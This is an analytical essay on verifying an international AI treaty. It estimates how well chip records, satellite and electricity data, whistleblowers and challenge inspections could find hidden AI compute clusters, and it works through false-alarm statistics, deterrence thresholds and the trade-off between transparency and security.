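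Chinese officials' records of the imports or purchases helped both investigations. Importing these chips breaks American law, not Chinese law, so Chinese buyers had little reason to hide them from their own government. A state building a hidden cluster could keep the chips out of its own customs and procurement records. Even accurate records would show only that chips had entered the country, and monitors would still have to find the building that housed them.

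Chips that report their own location would narrow this gap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in the idea among American policymakers, and *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses its cost and value for enforcing export controls. Under a treaty, monitors would know to look for a chip that stopped reporting, but they would not know where to look. They would get no warning from older chips without the feature.

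### How many chips a state could hold back

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing capacity China could divert under Plan A, assuming that China starts a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. With 80% confidence, the project expects China to obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of 200 million worldwide in the scenario. The project's median at one stage was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that monitors find the chips later.

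A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape that treaty's controls, but says nobody knows. These numbers are much lower than the AI Futures Project's, but the world also has far fewer chips now than in that project's scenario. The guess is 0.05% to 2.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's records, which covers the AI Futures Project's entire range when it is also expressed as a share.

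Both estimates concern how many chips a state could collect, not how likely monitors are to find the cluster it builds with them. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard, since the United States might have good reason to suspect a diversion of 1% and still be unable to convince its allies. But even the low end of the AI Futures Project's range would supply two clusters of 100,000 chips, so a treaty cannot rely on chip records alone.

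### Buildings, heat and electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten rated three ways of finding the building. The first three rows of the table apply to a building whose owner is not trying to hide it.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Images from aircraft or drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
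| Electricity use | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of the three, if the owner hides the cluster | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The satellite ratings depend mainly on cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but it needs only about 2,000 square meters of space. A row of towers beside a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 needs only ordinary air conditioners, similar to those in 43% of American commercial buildings.

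Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, which helps somewhat in finding clusters of 1,000 chips. But unlike satellites, aircraft need permission to fly over a country, and a government with a secret data center can refuse it.

The claim that satellites can detect clusters of 10,000 chips rests largely on one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Those four used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

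The perfect score above 10 megawatts means little without a false-alarm rate, because a program that labeled every building a data center would also miss none. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give that rate or the number of large sites in the sample. If there were 20, a program that recognized only 86% of such sites would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

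Knowing where to look is also harder than recognizing a data center in a picture. Epoch AI usually starts with news stories, permits and other documents, then uses satellite images to identify cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to find this way, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity. One hundred megawatts can power about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A search that starts from public documents can therefore miss clusters ten times as large as those Clymer's program reliably recognized.

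A government could instead run such a program on images of an entire country. It would then have to rule out every ordinary building the program flagged by mistake. Older images could help, because even low-resolution satellites can detect land clearing and new buildings, though not chips moved into an existing building.

Heat images can show whether a site is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The Pulitzer Center reported that 25 years of satellite images show a patch of warmer ground around a data center in Pando, Uruguay. In both cases, people already knew where the site was. A bitcoin mine also gives off the same kind of heat as an AI cluster, so heat alone does not distinguish the two.

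Electricity records have a similar problem. A data center's power use hardly drops at night, unlike that of most commercial buildings, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also use power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, enough for about a thousand clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses no more power than many of the millions of ordinary businesses in the United States.

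Monitors also need a utility's cooperation to see its records, and a government hiding a cluster is unlikely to allow that. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider electricity data a supplement to images. Using both, monitors may find suspicious power use in a building that looks ordinary, or too much cooling equipment at one with normal-looking bills.

They discuss two further methods without rating them. Intercepting a cluster's communications would reveal little about a training run, because most of the traffic stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby.

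All of these methods work less well against an owner who takes precautions. Koopmanschap and Barten still think hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe their analysis of concealment as uncertain. They also note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect, so their ratings could understate what a government can find.

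### Spies and whistleblowers

Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a cluster housed in an ordinary-looking building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. One model for rewarding them is an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

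The strongest reason to expect a large project to come to light is that it has many potential informants. Informants helped expose most of the secret weapons projects described earlier. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is over 99% with 500 people, 63% with 100, and 18% with 20. The experts a project would want to recruit are also few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier AI development.

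But the 1% figure is invented, and insiders do not decide independently. They may share the same loyalties and fear the same police, so a state that can keep one quiet may be able to keep most quiet. The Soviet biological weapons program employed whole institutes, yet stayed hidden for 14 years.

AI research also leaves fewer traces than a weapons program. Scher notes that its only inputs with much physical presence are chips and data centers, and that it needs relatively few chips. About half of the new algorithms behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But a project that must also run large experiments needs a bigger cluster, which is easier to find.

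Automation may weaken human sources the most. If AI systems do most of the research, a project that once needed 500 people might need only 20. In the example above, that would reduce its chance of exposure within a year from over 99% to 18%. The treaty might make this worse by banning automated research only after AI had learned to do it. Construction workers and technicians would still know about the building but might not know its purpose.

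Formal powers could help monitors follow up on a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site that the host cannot legally refuse. No member has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to obstruct it. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. Lie detectors would add little for now, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The CIA nevertheless requires its staff to take the tests.

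### Combining several methods

Monitors could use several of these methods at once. Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of finding a particular cluster within a year. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so together they have a 66% chance of finding it. Monitors would need six such methods to pass the 83% threshold for a prize of 10.

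The three methods together find fewer clusters if one precaution defeats them all. Suppose half of all owners take that precaution and each method still finds 30% of all clusters. Each method must then find 60% of the unprotected half. If the methods work independently within that half, together they find 94% of it, or 47% of all clusters. If they all find the same clusters, together they find only 30%.

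| Relationship between the three methods | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|
| Each succeeds only where the others fail | 90% |
| Independent | 66% |
| One precaution defeats all three in half of cases | 47% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% |
| Independent, but monitors act only if two agree | 22% |

Electricity data and images seem strongly connected as detection methods, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent. A normal-looking building can have an unusual power bill, but by their own ratings, both methods weaken as the cluster shrinks, and deliberate concealment defeats both at 10,000 H100-equivalents. An informant does not depend on how a building looks or how much power it uses, so adding human sources to satellites probably helps more than adding aircraft, though small clusters also tend to have fewer staff who could inform.

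Each method alone produces many false leads. A government that acts only when two methods agree (last row of the table) will make fewer mistaken accusations, but its chance of finding the cluster drops from 66% to 22%.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that combined detection methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a training operation spread across several sites. This may be right, but nobody has yet used these methods together for this purpose.

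Repeated searches can miss the same clusters each time, just as combined methods can. If a method has an independent 30% chance of finding each cluster every year, it will find 83% of clusters within five years. But if it finds 30% of clusters because only 30% have visible cooling equipment, it may find all of those in the first year and none afterwards. Gan's model assumes a constant detection rate, so it fits a search that depends on new events, such as an employee defecting, better than one that depends on the same satellite images year after year. A treaty can therefore rely on time to make up for weak detection only if its methods keep bringing in new information.

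### Measurements and guesses

Only one of the main figures comes from a test of detection, and the test did not involve concealment.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Owners known for 15.7 of 20.2 million chips | Estimate from sales and company accounts |
| Buildings known for 15% of those chips | Count based on images and documents, limited to large sites |
| Every site above 10 megawatts recognized, and none of four below | Test of Clymer's classifier |
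| Ratings at four cluster sizes | Judgment by Koopmanschap and Barten, based on cooling and power needs |
| 25% of chip smuggling detected | Assumption by Epoch AI, partly from other crimes |
| 0.1 to 1.4% of world capacity diverted | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| 30% for each method | Invented for illustration |

No public source gives a tested probability of finding a cluster that its owner is hiding. Governments could begin to measure it by asking analysts to find their own country's secret data centers without inside help, but a high probability would be hard to establish this way. The analysts would have to find 17 hidden sites out of 17 to show with 95% confidence that the chance of detection exceeds 83%. To show that it exceeds 98.5%, the threshold for a prize of 100, they would have to find 199 out of 199, which is probably more secret data centers than any government has.

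## False alarms across thousands of data centers

A search for hidden clusters will also turn up buildings that only look like them. Monitors have to check these buildings or risk accusing a government that has complied with the treaty. The number of false alarms depends on how accurate the monitors' tests are and how many sites they examine.

### How many sites there are to screen

Nobody has a complete list of the world's data centers. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 exceed 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents. Pilz and Heim gave each range a 70% chance of containing the true number. For the largest sites, they added up the figures that big technology companies report and checked the total against the industry's power use. For smaller sites, they relied on sources that disagree.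 One directory listed about 2,200 colocation sites, where companies rent space for their own machines, and another source listed more than 8,500. If colocation sites make up 40% of all data centers, the world has about 5,500 data centers by the first count and about 21,000 by the second. Pilz and Heim expected these counts to miss many sites in China and many small sites that companies run for themselves.

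Newer counts fall in the same range. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence into an inventory of 9,946 data centers. A database from 451 Research lists over 13,000, including cryptocurrency mines. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) counts 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025. Synergy's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) reports that those companies had another 915 planned or under construction by August 2026.

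Few of these sites do much AI work. Xie and colleagues expect AI-oriented data centers to make up 4% of all data centers by 2030, though 29% of the power capacity. But it is hard to tell from the outside which ones they are. When they looked for public evidence about 451 candidates, Xie and colleagues could confirm AI use at only 181. They left the others unresolved, because a site may have AI chips even if there is no published evidence of them.

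A hidden cluster may also be in a building that is not listed as a data center in any directory, so monitors have to consider everything that resembles one. At 10 megawatts, this includes cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and university campuses. At 1 megawatt, Koopmanschap and Barten add hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. They can narrow the number of data centers above 1 megawatt only to between 1,325 and 30,000.

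A treaty could shorten the list by requiring owners to register their data centers, so that monitors could concentrate on unregistered ones. But some owners would forget or misunderstand the rule. If 1% of 20,000 owners failed to register, monitors would find 200 unregistered data centers, nearly all of them unregistered by mistake.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose there is one hidden cluster among 10,000 sites. Monitors have a test that flags a hidden cluster 90% of the time and flags an innocent site 1% of the time. The test will probably flag the cluster, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent sites. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged site really has the cluster:

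(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) = 0.9 / 100.89, or about 0.9%.

Although the test is good, more than 99% of its flags are false alarms because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones.

A second test of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It has a 90% chance of flagging the cluster, so the chance that both tests flag it is 81%. Of the 100 innocent sites that the first test flagged, the second flags about one. The chance that a site with two flags has the cluster is therefore 0.81 / 1.81, or about 45%. If a third such test also flagged the site, the chance would be 99%.

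These figures assume that a hidden cluster exists. If monitors think there is only a 10% chance of one anywhere, a single flag is right 0.09% of the time and a double flag about 7% of the time. Governments that trust each other more should therefore demand more evidence before believing an accusation. An unsuccessful search also lowers the chance that a cluster exists, from 10% to about 2% if the two tests have an 81% chance of finding an existing cluster.

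Cluster size matters because small sites far outnumber large ones. The figures in this table are for one hidden cluster and the same two tests throughout.

| Sites to screen | Innocent sites flagged by one test | Chance that one flag is right | Chance that two flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 3 | 21% | 96% |
| 1,325 | 13 | 6% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 21% |
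| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.009% | 0.8% |

The first two rows are the low and high estimates for data centers above 10 megawatts, where two good tests would be nearly enough to justify an accusation. The last row is closer to the situation for a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents, which would look similar to millions of ordinary businesses. In practice, the tests would also be less accurate for such small clusters, so the table overstates how well they would work.

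The most doubtful assumption is that the two tests make errors independently. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, can look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. If the second test also flags half of the 100 innocent sites flagged by the first, only 1.6% of the sites flagged twice are hidden AI clusters. To be useful, a second test has to check something that distinguishes AI chips from whatever triggered the first false alarm, such as purchase records or the type of machine inside.

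### What false alarms do to deterrence

The break-even formula assumed that a government that complies always receives C. Suppose instead that the other parties wrongly treat it as a cheater with probability a, and that it then receives R, the payoff of a detected cheater. Complying is now worth C − a × (C − R), and the break-even detection probability becomes

p ≥ (T − C + a × (C − R)) / (T − R).

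In the running example, this raises the threshold from 32% to 39% if a is 10%, and to 45% if a is 20%. Complying now carries a risk too, so cheating looks less risky by comparison.

The size of a depends on how much evidence the other parties require before making an accusation. According to Pilz and Heim, about a third of the world's data centers are in the United States and 20% are in China. If there were 10,000 sites worldwide and failing two tests led to an accusation, a compliant United States would have a 28% chance of at least one false accusation in each round of screening, and a compliant China would have an 18% chance. The thresholds would then be 51% for the United States and 44% for China. If an accusation required three failed tests, both chances would drop below 1%, and false accusations would barely affect the thresholds.

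Strictly, p in this formula is the chance that the other parties punish a cheater for any reason, including a false alarm at one of its ordinary data centers. If false alarms hit cheaters as often as everyone else, they raise p along with the threshold, and monitors need no better chance of finding the cluster than they would without false alarms. With a at 10%, a 32% chance of finding the cluster gives a 39% chance of punishment. But a cheater has a strong reason to make its other sites look compliant, while a compliant government may not bother. A false accusation may also leave a compliant government with less than the 1.0 that a race is worth. In Gan's example, it receives 0.6 if its rivals restart their research before it can respond. In that case, when a is 20%, monitors need a 36% chance of finding the cluster, even if false alarms are equally common for cheaters.

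Heavy penalties make false alarms more damaging. Suppose a detected cheater ends up with a payoff of −20. A compliant government with a 10% chance of receiving this penalty by mistake can expect only 0.25 from the treaty, less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race, so it would do better not to sign. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance of a false accusation is below 6.7%. With a penalty of −5, the limit is 20%. A treaty that relies on severe punishment to make up for weak monitoring therefore needs a lower rate of false accusations than one with mild punishment.

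False alarms also make a correct finding less likely to lead to any penalty. After several false accusations, governments may doubt the next one, and a real cheater can claim that it is another mistake.

### Where to set the alarm

Most tests produce a score, not a yes or no. A program that reads satellite images might score every building by how closely it resembles a data center, and monitors would have to decide how high a score must be for them to flag the building. A lower cutoff catches more hidden clusters but flags more innocent sites.

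The table shows the choice for the test used above, assuming that the scores of innocent sites and hidden clusters follow bell curves of the same width and that, as before, there is one cluster among 10,000 sites.

| Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the cluster | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 70% | 7% |
| 1 | 46% | 31% |

Raising the cutoff until the test flags only one innocent site cuts the chance of finding the cluster to 46%. Two successive tests, each with the looser cutoff of 100, also leave about one innocent site flagged but have an 81% chance of finding the cluster. Monitors therefore do better with several fairly lenient tests than with a single strict one, as long as the later tests provide new information.

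Each extra test adds another chance to miss the cluster. The chance that all three tests flag it is 73%, below the 83% needed to deter a government seeking a prize of 10. Monitors can make up part of the shortfall by lowering the first test's threshold for flagging a site. If that test flags 500 innocent sites instead of 100, the chance of catching the cluster rises to 79%, and a site flagged by all three tests is still a real cluster 94% of the time. Monitors would then have 400 more sites to examine in the second round, which is practical if they only read documents but not if they send inspectors.

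### Different standards for screening, inquiry and punishment

How sure monitors should be before they act depends on what the action does to an innocent party. Let K be the harm from acting against an innocent site or state, and L the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. If q is the chance of guilt, acting is worthwhile when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × K, which means when

q > K / (K + L).

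Buying a sharper satellite image of a warehouse does almost no harm to its owner. If that harm is a ten-thousandth of the harm from missing a cluster, a 0.01% chance that the site is hiding one is enough to justify buying the image. Every site starts with that chance if there is one cluster among 10,000 sites. An inspection is more intrusive. If inspecting an innocent site does a hundredth as much harm as missing a cluster, monitors should be about 1% sure before they inspect, which is roughly how sure they would be after one flag. If a mistaken punishment would do nine times as much harm as a missed cluster, governments should be 90% sure before they punish, and two flags would leave them well short of that.

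The same rule sets an alarmingly low threshold for punishment when the cluster could bring a decisive advantage. If missing it would be ten times as bad as wrecking a sound agreement, the threshold is only 9% certainty. A frightened government might reason this way, and governments do act on mistaken suspicions, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The best protection is a useful step between suspicion and punishment, because if a quick inspection can settle the matter, no government has to decide whether to punish at 9% certainty.

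Xie and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their statistical model uses features such as power capacity and cooling to identify groups of sites where AI use is more common, but they do not use it to draw conclusions about any one site. Daley wants an AI treaty to include a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Such steps would suit evidence that is worrying but too weak to justify ending an agreement.

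A refusal to cooperate is evidence of cheating but not proof, because compliant governments have secrets too. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would learn about his security services and help foreign powers attack him. If 90% of cheaters and 30% of compliant governments would refuse an inspection, a refusal triples the odds of guilt. It would raise the probability of guilt from 45% to 71%, but from 0.9% to only 2.7%.

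### Inspectors, time and money

Inspections have usually been scarce. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that New START allowed each side 18 a year. At that pace, inspectors would need more than five years to visit the roughly 101 sites that a single test flags among 10,000. If they picked 18 of those sites at random, they would have only a 16% chance of visiting the hidden cluster that year, half of what the running example requires. If a second test narrowed the list to about two sites, 18 inspections would be more than enough. A treaty with a small quota of visits therefore depends heavily on analysts who can rule out innocent sites remotely.

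Staff and money are smaller problems. If each visit took ten inspectors two weeks, including travel and reports, 100 visits a year would require about 43 full-time inspectors. Pilz and Heim estimate that operating a large data center costs at least several million dollars a year per megawatt. At $5 million per megawatt, a typical new site of 20 megawatts would waste about $1 million if it stopped all work for three and a half days. The owner might also lose customers. Even so, 100 such stoppages would cost far less than building one large AI data center.

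The workload should fall after the first year, because monitors can take a cryptocurrency mine off the list once they have seen what is inside. They would have to check it again eventually, because a government that knows which buildings inspectors have cleared could hide a cluster in one of them. New sites would also keep appearing. Synergy Research Group reports that the capacity of the largest companies' data centers grew by 36% in the year to August 2026.

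The time that checks take is a bigger problem, because it uses up part of the response window, just as a slow response does. If the checks take three months out of a window of 12, monitors have nine months to produce the first flag, and the detection rate needed for deterrence rises by a third, from 0.032 to 0.043 findings a month. If the window is only three months, the same checks use up all of it. The checks protect innocent governments, but there is least time for them when a cluster could produce benefits fastest.

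### When transparency threatens security

The secrets that inspections expose may be a greater burden than any of these. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states so rarely agree to arms control when they could in principle negotiate the same outcome without spending heavily on weapons. Their main explanation is monitoring. A treaty has to make a state's weapons visible enough to assure its rivals that it is complying, but not so visible that they can exploit what they learn. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the states arm themselves even though both would prefer a deal.

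In the running example, at the start of the pause, each country is still 0.64 better off than in a race after paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. If inspections expose secrets that a government values at more than this, it would rather race. After a year of pausing, the margin is only 0.30. More intrusive inspections might find more clusters but expose enough secrets to make the agreement impossible.

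According to Harack and colleagues, this tradeoff is mild if the inspectors learn only whether the state is complying, or if intelligence agencies already know everything else the inspection would reveal. It is severe if sensitive information is mixed up with the evidence of compliance. The location of an army's AI chips is an example, because monitors want a list of sites that an enemy could use to choose targets.

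Evidence is harder to separate from secrets in some technologies than in others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control in *Dual Use Deception*, and Daley recounts their comparison of missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology. Other states can see and count silos from outside. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but a single cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists, spies and the military.

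This matters especially for false alarms, because the government that suffers the exposure has done nothing wrong. A hundred mistaken flags a year would give a rival a hundred reasons to look inside buildings that interest it. The rival might even exaggerate its suspicion of a military site to see inside. Secrecy can also make false alarms more common, because a military data center with no public records and a guarded perimeter looks much like a hidden cluster. The owner of such a site is also the least willing to let anyone check it.

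Governments sometimes accept intrusive inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty about what a rival will do. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings may hedge with a lightly monitored one. Negotiators of an AI treaty may therefore have to wait for a political opening as well as better monitoring equipment.

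### Challenge inspections under two treaties

Existing treaties offer two models for acting on a suspicion. The first, the Chemical Weapons Convention, makes inspections hard to stop. A member sends a request identifying the site and explaining its suspicion to the director-general and executive council of the organization that runs the convention. The council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The requesting state may ask to send an observer. The host can refuse, but the refusal goes into the final report.

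The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but it can wait up to 108 hours after their arrival before letting them in. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. This schedule suits chemical weapons, which leave residues, but it has gaps when applied to AI. A truck could take away a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents before anyone starts recording vehicles. A cluster of 10,000 would be much harder to move, but its owner could copy the models elsewhere and erase the evidence of what the chips had been doing.

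The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, makes inspections harder to start. Any member could request one, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. The council would have 96 hours to decide, and inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. Wasil and colleagues note that the inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers. While an area that size in a desert might contain one suspicious building, in Northern Virginia it would contain a great many innocent data centers, because that region and the Beijing area together have 17% of the largest companies' data center capacity.

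The chemical rule allows nearly every requested inspection to go ahead, including those based on false suspicions. The test-ban rule filters out weak cases but may also block good ones if the suspected state has enough allies. Under both treaties, the council can consider making a state pay for a frivolous request, which discourages abuse. For hidden clusters, the chemical rule fits better where the response window is short, and the number of sites is a reason to limit how many requests each state can make in a year.

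States have not used the chemical convention's challenge inspections even when suspicion was strong. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on April 7, 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection could have tested the evidence for that site before anyone attacked it. The case suggests that governments won't necessarily request an inspection before using force just because a treaty allows one. They may think inspections are too slow, or fear that a clever host will keep inspectors from finding anything.

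### Managed access and its limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through "managed access", which lets the host negotiate what inspectors see inside a site. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. It must then try to satisfy the inspectors' concerns in some other way. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which inspectors would learn that a data center is not carrying out a forbidden training run without learning what it is doing instead.

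Inspectors looking for hidden clusters may need to know even less. They first need to find out whether the building contains unregistered AI chips, and they can often do that by looking at the machines with every screen turned off. The specialized machines in a bitcoin mine, for instance, look different from AI servers. Checking a random sample of racks also works well. Suppose a data center has 400 racks, and its owner has hidden 1,000 H100s among them. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the chips would fill about 32 racks. If the inspectors choose which racks to open and nobody can move the chips during the visit, opening 28 racks gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 32, by the formula that nuclear inspectors use for cans of plutonium. The owner would keep more than nine-tenths of the racks private.

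Managed access is weaker when a site legitimately has AI chips. Inspectors then need to know whether the chips are registered and what they are computing, and checking the computations could expose the owner's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose devices that monitor chips without disclosing their work, along with a jointly verified data center that could analyze sensitive evidence and report only whether it shows a violation. They think a serious effort could make this possible within a few years. They also describe hardware that would let monitors supervise military chips without knowing their exact location. Keeping the location secret would protect the chips from attack, but if satellite analysts flagged the building, the government would have to either confirm what was inside or leave the suspicion unanswered.

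Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley considers it still conjecture that this can work against a hostile state. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but a treaty would involve many repeated reports that a rival could combine with satellite images, job advertisements and trade data. The pattern of reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

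Even perfect access to one building shows only whether the cluster is in that building. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can easily show what it has but struggles to show that it has nothing else. They think the finite supply of computing power helps somewhat, because the more of a country's chips monitors can account for, the smaller any hidden cluster must be. A falsely accused government could therefore defend itself better with a complete account of its chips than by opening one warehouse after another, but only if the other side trusts the production and import records behind the account.

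Governments could find out how serious the problem is before they negotiate a treaty. Daley recommends joint tests of what proposed systems can detect and what information they leak, and cites as a precedent an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the test-ban treaty. False-alarm rates are much easier to measure than the chance of finding a hidden cluster, because ordinary data centers are plentiful. If a system raised no false alarms at 299 randomly chosen innocent sites, governments could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would require the same result at about 3,000 sites, fewer than a third of those in the inventory by Xie and colleagues.
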